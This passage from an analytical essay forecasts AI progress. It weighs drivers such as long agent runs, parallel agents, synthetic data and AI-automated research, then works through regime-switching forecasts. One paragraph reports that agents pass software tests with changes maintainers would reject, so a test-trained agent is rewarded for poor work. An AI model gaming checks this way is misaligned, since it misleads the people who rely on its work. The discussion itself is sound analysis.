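The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because a best-so-far score can never fall and averaging hundreds of runs produces a smooth line that many formulas would match. Three other S-curves had typical errors of about 0.40 points, against 0.39 for the chosen one, while a logarithmic curve without a ceiling had an error of 0.72. The data clearly show flattening but hardly favour one S-curve over another. The prediction test also extends the time by less than a factor of two.

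If the curve is right, more time alone can't drive progress for long. Fitting the formula to Claude Opus 4.8's scores in the table gives a ceiling of about 55. A second 12 hours would add roughly 1.8 points, and the 24 hours after that about 1 more. Switching to a better model helps far more, since Opus 4.8 scored almost as much in 2 hours as GPT-5.4 did in 12.

The researchers also measured learning speed, defined as the gain in score over the first two hours, on 18 tasks where the models' first attempts all scored around 7 points out of 100. The gain rose roughly eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the fitted trend doubles about every three months. *China’s ByteDance discovers new scaling law that could sustain AI boom* (Chen, 2026) describes agents that double their learning speed by interacting with real environments for long periods. But the doubling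 is between successive generations of models, so better pretraining and RL could explain it. It also can't continue for long, because a model that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93.

Interaction time has the best-measured return of the candidates here, but it has little room to grow while the model's weights stay fixed. It is also a form of inference compute, with the same recurring cost. If developers train the next model on records of long runs, the input to scale becomes the number and variety of real tasks, and the *EdgeBench* curve can't predict what that would yield.

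### Many agents in parallel

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, lists large collectives of agents as one of four routes to AI more capable than large human organisations. Copying a model is easy, so the number of agents can grow as fast as the supply of chips allows.

In the simplest arrangement, every agent attempts the whole task and a checker picks the best result. Suppose the quality of the attempts follows a bell curve. The table shows the expected quality of the chosen attempt, in standard deviations above the average. In the last column, the checker's scores correlate with true quality at 0.5, which halves the gain.

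| Agents | Perfect checker | Poor checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

The cost rises tenfold with each row, but the gain gets smaller. A thousand agents with the poor checker do about as well as ten with the perfect one. So for work that is hard to judge, improving the checker can help as much as using a hundred times as many agents.

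Agents that share their findings can do better than this, but they can't divide every task. One *EdgeBench* task asked an agent running GPT-5.5 to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves. In 12 hours it made 224 submissions, and only 27 of them improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. Each improvement built on earlier ones. If other agents had tested all the alternatives at each step at once, the work would still have taken 27 rounds instead of 224, making it at most about eight times faster. The real speed-up would be smaller, because the agent also learned from its failures.

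Agents also have to keep one another informed. Ten agents form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so letting every agent talk to every other one quickly becomes unmanageable. A coordinator can reduce the traffic but must then read every agent's results. In large software projects, where a change in one module can break another, someone also has to make the pieces work together.

Six agents that don't communicate could have run the six two-hour restarts at the same time, reaching 36.1 points in 2 hours, while a single agent reached 43.0 in one 12-hour run. The total agent time is the same, so working in parallel would have been faster but produced a lower score. More agents can be added in parallel, but returns diminish steeply when they work independently, and every agent needs the same chips as the other drivers of progress.

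### Synthetic data and automatically built tasks

Chen also reports Epoch AI's warning that publicly available human text could run out within six years. Developers can use models to produce more training data. They may have a model rephrase documents or invent exercises, train a small model on a larger one's answers, or keep only the reasoning that led to a correct result. Genewein and colleagues think that training on data a model generates by interacting with simulations and the real world may overcome a shortage of good data relatively smoothly.

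Training a model only on another model's output loses information. Suppose a fact appears in one of every thousand documents. If a model learns this frequency exactly and then writes a thousand new documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. The next model, trained only on those documents, can't learn it, and neither can later models trained the same way. Rare facts and unusual styles disappear first. Developers can prevent this by keeping the original text in the training data and by adding information from outside the model, such as the result of running a program.

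Filtered synthetic text can also teach a particular skill better than the average web page. Microsoft's Phi models are some evidence for this, since they made large gains without getting bigger. But a developer who wants a model to exceed its teacher model needs a way to recognise answers that are better than the ones the teacher usually gives.

Automatically built RL tasks have the same problem. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones. If the model solves half of the problems, about 5% of the attempts it gets rewarded for are wrong. If it solves only 2% of them, the figure is 71%, because wrong answers are much more common. A checker that works well on easy tasks can therefore reward mostly wrong answers on hard ones, and developers need the hard tasks to advance the most capable models.

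Even software tests, which are among the better automatic checkers, pass a lot of poor work. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. An agent trained to pass those tests would receive the same reward for the changes maintainers would reject as for the ones they would accept.

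Synthetic data and tasks meet the first test, since computers can produce them in any quantity. But their share is no longer small, because current RL already consists largely of models learning from their own attempts. The most room for growth is in subjects where automatic checking is poor today. A reliable automatic judge of work such as legal advice or research plans would extend RL to a much larger share of human work. It could also raise the level of performance RL can reach, much as harder problems do in mathematics.

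### AI doing AI research

AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI. This speeds up the discovery of better pretraining methods, RL tasks and inference software. Unlike the other candidates, it improves models only through other drivers, so it multiplies their growth and can't replace them. If those drivers could produce little further improvement, faster research would only bring that improvement sooner.

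We can estimate the size of this effect from Genewein and colleagues' figures for effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were additional chips. They estimate that hardware improvements multiply effective compute by 1.5 a year, investment by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3, for a total of about 11. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic research and changed nothing else, the algorithmic factor would rise from 3 to 9 and the total to about 34. On a logarithmic scale, that is 45% faster growth. To double overall growth, algorithmic research would have to run 3.2 times as fast.

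AI developers' own measurements show large gains but are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. According to The Decoder, Anthropic believes this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview raised their output fourfold, though the company thinks the true figure is somewhat lower.

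Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, provided that the new code is as good as the old. Others at METR disagree. Under a standard economic formula, if coding has a weight of one third in a project and the amount of everything else stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output, because 8^(1/3) = 2.

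METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside check. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's team examined data on unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR found that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speedup to AI. If that share is right, Anthropic would have moved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

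Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic may therefore have sped up partly by catching up. Infobae adds that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and that the index could exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. But METR's figure would be too low if AI takes over more of the research and speeds it up further.

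The attribution to AI is even less certain. Ruling out faster growth in training compute doesn't show that AI was the cause, and other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The company says it redacted evidence to avoid helping other developers speed up, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

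For now, humans still choose the direction of AI research. METR learned that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly as an assistant, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and repeated its finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that Claude can match or beat skilled humans at running a well-specified experiment but still falls far short of them in choosing goals.

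How much this weakness matters depends on where algorithmic progress comes from. Genewein and colleagues attribute it largely to many small improvements, which fast, well-run experiments can supply. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the change from LSTMs to transformers produced most of the efficiency gain they could explain. If most progress comes from such rare changes, choosing the right experiment helps much more than running a hundred a day.

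AI research could also speed itself up. If a month of progress improves the research tools enough to bring an extra half-month, which brings a quarter-month, and so on, the total is two months. If each month of progress brought at least another full month, the sum would have no limit. Genewein and colleagues consider such runaway growth possible in principle but point out that frictions in finite systems usually turn it into an S-curve. For AI research, they say, nobody knows when those frictions will set in.

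AI-led research has an input that can be scaled up and a return that has been measured, though the estimate is very uncertain. It may already count as a driver of progress at Anthropic, where its share is no longer small. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it is plausible that the company's models of 15 July had crossed the early warning threshold that Anthropic set for this kind of research. How much more AI-led research can contribute depends on human judgement and on chips for experiments.

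### Was RL on reasoning foreseeable in 2023?

A forecaster applying these tests in 2023 would probably have listed RL on reasoning. By then, researchers had shown that language models solved more mathematics problems when they wrote out the steps. RL had produced superhuman Go programs from wins and losses alone. Developers already used a little RL to make chatbots follow instructions, so they had the tools and could spend much more on it. Mathematics and programming supplied problems with answers that a computer could check.

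In September 2023, a forecaster could have named scaling RL and inference compute as a possible next driver of progress, but she would have had little basis for predicting when it would arrive or how large the gain would be. OpenAI published its graphs of test scores against both kinds of compute only when it launched o1 in September 2024, so outsiders got the best evidence for the new driver at the same time as the first product built on it.

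Her list would also have included some disappointments. In 2023, programmers built agents by running GPT-4 in a loop, letting it set its own subtasks and act on them. These agents had an obvious input to scale and used almost no compute. But GPT-4's time horizon was only a few minutes, and most long runs went wrong. Agents became much more useful once RL had improved the models.

Genewein and colleagues treat paradigm shifts as a separate route from scaling, and they call AI progress notoriously difficult to predict. For true paradigm shifts, this nearly amounts to calling them unpredictable. RL on reasoning is a weak counterexample because it combined existing parts. The four tests can identify a method that already works on a small scale, as reasoning did in 2023, but they would miss an idea that nobody has tried, because it has no input to measure or return to plot.

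### What each candidate would look like in public data

Benchmark scores can show that the trend has changed without showing why. The changes that Epoch AI groups under the label "reasoning" arrived too close together in 2024 for forecasters to separate their effects. To identify the next driver, they need comparisons that hold most factors fixed.

| Candidate | Sign in public data | What could produce the same sign |
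|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | One model gets better at new tasks months after release, with the same tools and spending | The developer quietly replaces the model |
| Long interaction | Scores keep rising on the second and third day, where older models levelled off | A better base model |
| Parallel agents | A group beats a single agent that gets the same total number of tokens | A better checker |
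| Synthetic data and tasks | Small models improve at fixed training compute, including on work that is hard to check | Better human data, or imitation of a larger model |
| AI-led research | Algorithms improve faster at fixed compute, with a rising share of the advances coming from AI | More researchers or more money |

METR has begun to collect data for the last row. One of its notes classifies human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another, by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, examines whether the rate of discovery has risen in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. These records come from outside the companies, but they cover small problems that suit automated search. AI may therefore contribute more to them than to a frontier training run.

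Public data also arrive late. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could still have argued that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. Without those scores, a forecaster could have mistaken a change in the rate of progress for a single jump.

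## Forecasting with a chance of a switch

A forecaster who can't name the next driver can assign a probability to a switch and work out how much that probability should change the forecast. *Forecasting with Breaks* (Clements and Hendry, 2006) treats a break as a permanent change in a model's parameters and separates breaks that come before the forecast from those that come after it. After a recent break, the forecaster has little data on the current growth rate, and a future break can make the forecast wrong even if she has estimated that rate perfectly.

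### Treating switches as noise

A forecaster who fits a straight line to the scores assumes that progress returns to the line after every surprise. A random walk with drift drops that assumption:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the score in year t, μ is the drift (the average yearly gain), and n is that year's random shock, with a standard deviation of K. Each shock changes the level permanently, so the next forecast starts from the latest score. This works well after a level shift, when a fitted line would wrongly predict that scores will come back down. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster adds τ times the estimated drift to the latest score. The estimated drift is the total gain over the past m years divided by m, so only the first and last scores affect it.

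Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly the errors of this method grow:

expected squared error / K² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The first τ in the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated drift, which repeats every year. The factor in front is there because the forecaster also has to estimate K. The table gives the square root, which is the typical error as a multiple of one year's noise.

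| Years ahead | 5 past gains | 16 past gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They went back to each past year, made forecasts from the six most recent years of data, and compared them with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

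To match them, Farmer and Lafond let part of each year's shock carry over into the next year. A new driver would produce that pattern, since one year of unusually fast progress would tend to follow another. But the pattern can also arise because many of the yearly figures are averages over the year.

Some of the 53 cost trends clearly broke. Farmer and Lafond didn't model the breaks, but the forecast errors they measured include the effects of those breaks. They concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts. Longer histories also gave better forecasts, up to the 16 years they tested in detail, as one would expect if growth rates seldom change.

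That is encouraging for trend extrapolation, but the result benefited from hindsight. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, that showed no significant improvement over their full records. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop.

The method also adapts slowly to a slope change. If growth rises from 8 to 15 points a year, a forecaster who averages the last five years of growth will raise her estimate by only 1.4 points each year and take five years to reach the new rate.

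### Letting growth switch between rates

A regime-switching model is meant for this problem. In Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, average growth takes one of several values and occasionally jumps between them. A simple version is

growth(t) = μ(s) + ε(t)

Pr(regime j this year, given regime i last year) = p(i, j)

Here s is the regime in year t, μ(s) is its average growth, and ε is noise. Hamilton applied his model to US output after the Second World War, which alternated between expansion and recession. A typical recession lowered output permanently by about 3%. A short period of growth at a different rate can therefore have a lasting effect on the level, as the catch-up in RL compute would.

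Forecasters can't observe the regime directly, so they have to infer it from growth. Suppose growth on Epoch's index averages 15 points a year in the fast regime and 8 in the slow one, and the fast regime has a 25% chance of ending at the start of each year. The record score rose by 9.6, 14.2 and 17.0 points in the three years to September 2026. The standard deviation of those gains is about 4 points, which we can use as the yearly noise.

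If the forecaster is certain that last year was in the fast regime, she starts this year with a 75% probability that the fast regime continues. If the index then rises by only 10 points, which is near the slow rate, that probability falls to 61%, because such a rise is 1.9 times as likely in the slow regime as in the fast one. After a second year of 10 points, she still gives the fast regime a 30% probability.

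Hamilton's later survey, *Regime-Switching Models* (2005), describes a permanent switch as the special case where the chance of staying in the new regime is 100%. He considers it more natural in many cases to allow a return to the old regime, and the recovery of pretraining at OpenAI is a reason to do so when forecasting AI progress.

He also warns that forecasters can't use the usual likelihood-ratio test to determine how many regimes there are. If there is only one, the switching probabilities have no true values to estimate, and the test's standard thresholds no longer apply. He mentions comparing how well the models forecast as one alternative.

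### How much old data to keep

Both models need an estimate of current growth. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that keeping some data from before a break can give a better estimate than discarding all of it. The older data bias the estimate towards the old growth rate, but they also reduce its variance by averaging out noise. They are most useful when the break was small, little time has passed since it, and the series was less noisy before it.

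Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, give a simple formula for a random walk whose drift has changed once:

expected squared error / σ² = 1 + [λ · (W − B)/W]² + 1/W

W is the number of yearly gains in the average, and B is how many of them came after the break. If W is no larger than B, the middle term is zero. σ is the yearly noise, and λ is the size of the break divided by σ. The 1 stands for next year's noise, the middle term for bias, and 1/W for the error from averaging only a few years.

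Suppose growth rose from 8 to 15 points two years ago. The table shows the typical error of a forecast for next year, in points.

| Older years added | Yearly noise of 4 | Yearly noise of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 11.8 |

Adding the first older year improves the forecast only if the yearly noise is above about 5.7 points. The noise in Epoch's index is roughly 4 points, so dropping the old data is better. The case for dropping them is stronger in a longer forecast, because the bias adds up each year. Adding two older years would lower the estimated rate from 15 to 11.5 points a year, making a three-year forecast 10.5 points too low.

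This calculation assumes that the forecaster knows when the break happened, but the analyses of 2024 place it months apart. If she is unsure of the date, she can average the forecasts from several windows. If the last five annual gains were 8, 8, 8, 15 and 15, the averages over the latest two, three, four and five years are 15, 12.7, 11.5 and 10.8. Their mean is 12.5, which is closer to the new rate of 15 than the five-year average of 10.8.

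Pesaran and Pick found that averaging forecasts from different estimation windows beats using a single window containing all the data, except when the break is very small. In their test on weekly returns from 20 stock-index futures, averaging had the lowest error on average, but many of the differences from rival methods were not statistically significant.

### A three-year forecast

The forecast below starts from GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 in September 2026. It assumes that the fast regime is still running and has a 25% chance of ending at the start of each year, and that once it ends, growth stays at 8 points a year.

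The chance of getting through three years without a switch is 0.75³, or 42%. Growth is then 45 points. An immediate switch gives 24 points. Weighting every path by its probability gives

0.25 · 24 + 0.19 · 31 + 0.14 · 38 + 0.42 · 45 ≈ 36 points

The average forecast for September 2029 is therefore a score of about 203. The median is 205 and the most likely score is 212. These numbers differ because the possible outcomes are lopsided, so a forecaster who reports only one should say which it is.

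So far, the possibility of a switch can only lower the forecast, although the 2024 switch raised growth. A third regime, with growth of 30 points a year, allows for another increase of about the same proportion as in 2024. In each year of the fast regime, there is a 10% chance of a switch to this faster one, in addition to the existing 25% chance of a switch to the slow one.

| Path | Growth over three years | Two regimes | Three regimes |
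|---|---|---|---|
| Slow from year 1 | 24 | 25% | 25% |
| Slow from year 2 | 31 | 19% | 16% |
| Slow from year 3 | 38 | 14% | 11% |
| No switch | 45 | 42% | 27% |
| Faster from year 3 | 60 | | 4% |
| Faster from year 2 | 75 | | 7% |
| Faster from year 1 | 90 | | 10% |
| Average growth | | 36 | 44 |

The average rises from 36 to 44 points, but the median stays at 38. The main change is in the upper tail. Without yearly noise, the chance of more than 45 points rises from zero to 21%. With noise of 4 points a year, the 95th percentile rises from 53 to 90. The tail would be much shorter if the faster regime lasted only one year. A fast first year followed by a return to 15 points a year would give 60 points instead of 90.

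### Setting the probability from a few events

The 25% has to come from a very small number of past switches. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, start with a prior distribution for the chance of staying in a regime, then update it with the lengths of past regimes. With a prior that treats every probability as equally likely, the estimate is

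yearly chance of a switch = (switches + 1) / (years + 2)

A fairly generous count gives three switches in the 14 years from the start of 2013 to the end of 2026: large-scale training runs in late 2015, transformers in 2017, and RL on reasoning in 2024. The estimate is then 4/16, or 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 44%. The count starts just after AlexNet because including it would guarantee a switch in the first year and bias the estimate upwards.

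| Yearly chance of a switch | Chance of none in three years | Average growth, two regimes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 41 |
| 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 44% | 18% | 31 |

The number of switches is debatable. A strict forecaster might count only the 2024 switch, because no broad capability index confirms the other two. That gives a 12.5% chance of a switch and an average of 40 points. Someone who adds the return of pretraining in 2026 gets 31% and 34 points.

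I would worry more about the direction of the switch than its probability. The count gives the chance of any switch, but the two-regime forecast treats every switch as a slowdown. If the same 25% is split evenly between slow growth of 8 points and faster growth of 30, the average becomes 50 points, above the 45 with no switch. Changing the direction of half the switches therefore moves the forecast by 14 points, compared with 10 for going from one end of the probability range to the other.

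Pesaran and colleagues tested their method on US Treasury bill rates. It forecast better than methods that ignored breaks, especially over long periods. This supports allowing for future switches in principle, but those rates have a far longer record than any AI index.

### What the calculation leaves out

A constant 25% yearly chance of a switch doesn't account for changes in returns, investment and chip supply. If pressure to switch builds up, the chance should rise over time. Yearly chances of 10%, 25% and 40% give average growth of 38 points over three years, while the same chances in the opposite order give 34 points. The chance of no switch in those three years is about 41% in either order.

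Hamilton notes that the probabilities of switching in a regime-switching model can depend on other variables, but that there are usually too few switches to estimate the relationship well. For AI, the forecaster would have to set that relationship by judgement, using bottom-up evidence on returns and compute.

The growth rate after the next switch is also unknown. Pesaran and colleagues draw each new regime's parameters from a common distribution, which they estimate from past regimes. If past rates were similar, a forecaster can use them to predict the next one fairly closely. But Epoch's index has only two past rates, 8 and 15 points a year. A standard 90% prediction interval based on them runs from −27 to 50 points a year, and the negative part is impossible because a record score can't fall. The 30 points in the example is therefore a scenario that the forecaster has to justify on other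 grounds.

Finally, the calculation assumes that she knows which regime she is in today. The events of 2024 give some idea of how long finding out takes. The first reasoning models came out on 12 September 2024, and METR noted a possible speed-up six months later. Epoch AI's study of 17 record scores used data up to December 2025, 15 months after the release. Epoch AI published its comparison of eight curves on held-back scores on 16 April 2026, four months after that.

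The recognition lag was therefore about six months for a first suspicion and 15 to 19 months for firmer evidence. A forecaster who kept adding 8 points a year for 19 months after growth had risen to 15 points a year would have been about 16 points too low, with about 11 points due to the outdated growth rate and about 5 due to the initial jump.

A slowdown could take longer to recognise than a jump. A jump is visible as soon as a model sets a surprising record, but a slowdown at first looks like an ordinary wait for the next record, such as the long one after GPT-4.

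If the fast regime has a 25% chance of ending each year, there is a 13% chance that it ended unnoticed in the past six months. Including that chance lowers the three-year average from 36 to about 34.5 points. If a slowdown could go unnoticed for 19 months, the chance rises to 37% and the average falls to about 32. These estimates don't account for the latest scores. GPT-6 Astra scored slightly above the fast line in September, which makes an unnoticed slowdown before then less likely.

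### A procedure

The forecaster should first choose a level of aggregation that matches her question. She needs a broad index to forecast general capability, but could use time horizons to forecast software work. Trends in company indexes and single benchmarks can break more sharply than the trend at the overall frontier, so she shouldn't apply a switch probability from one level to another.

Next, she lists the drivers now producing gains and the inputs they share. In late 2026 the list would include pretraining, RL, inference compute and, at Anthropic at least, AI-led research. Since all four need chips, she should include the risk of a chip shortage in her yearly chance of a slowdown.

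She then fits the trend with and without a break. Without a break, a simple fit to Epoch's index runs from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra and gives 11.7 points a year. With a break, the fit starts at o1-preview and gives 15.8, which the worked forecast rounds down to 15.

She weights the two fits by checking how well each would have predicted later scores. The table shows this check from two starting points, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026, using only the scores available at the time.

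| Score to predict | Actual | Without a break | With a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 156.2 | 154.9 | 157.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 167 | 162.1 | 164.6 |

The fit without a break was slightly better the first time and clearly worse the second. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest weighting the forecasts equally or in inverse proportion to their past errors. Inverse weighting by squared error gives about 74% of the weight to the fit with a break and 26% to the fit without one.

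Two tests are very few, so I would move those weights partway back towards equality. Epoch AI checked its own rankings more strictly. It reran the comparison after removing single observations, or blocks containing a tenth of the data, and kept every curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of the reruns. A forecaster could use the same rule to decide which models to keep.

The weights make almost no difference to this three-year forecast, since the fit without a break gives 35 points and the two-regime model gives 36. These forecasts agree partly by chance, because the first averages slow and fast years from the past and the second averages possible ones in the future. Over ten years they give 117 and 100 points. Half-year tests can help to choose the current growth rate, but they provide very little evidence about the chance that it will change within ten years.

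The interval should widen with the length of the forecast. The next table uses the two-regime model with yearly noise of 4 points.

| Years ahead | Average growth | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 4 to 21 |
| 3 | 36 | 18 to 53 |
| 5 | 56 | 31 to 83 |

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the growth rates, the noise and the 25% as known. The random-walk formula can't correct for this because it requires more than three past gains, and the noise estimate above used exactly three. A forecaster who considers a faster regime plausible should raise the upper end substantially, as in the three-regime example.

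Last, she writes down which observations would change her weights, and by how much. Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit, observable triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems independently completing software projects that last several weeks, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would require revising the assumptions behind forecasts of slow progress. They also advise combining several imperfect signals instead of relying on one.

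For the index forecast, the two-regime model supplies the triggers. The table assumes that the fast regime was running in September 2026.

| Record in September 2027 | Gain over the year | Chance that the fast regime is still running |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | 15 | 93% |
| 178.5 | 11.5 | 75% |
| 175 | 8 | 39% |
| 172 | 5 | 15% |

A record above about 190 would fit growth of 30 points a year better than growth of 15, so she should give the faster regime more weight. She should first check that Epoch hasn't changed the index's benchmarks or rescaled its scores.

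It is just as useful to decide in advance which evidence should count for little or nothing. Epoch expects the data-centre record to stay flat until the second half of 2027, so that flatness should not change the weights, and a few months without a new top score shouldn't change them much. But if OpenAI's log-perplexity stopped falling while growth in RL compute slowed, two drivers would be weakening at once, and the forecaster could raise the yearly chance of a slowdown before it appeared in the index.
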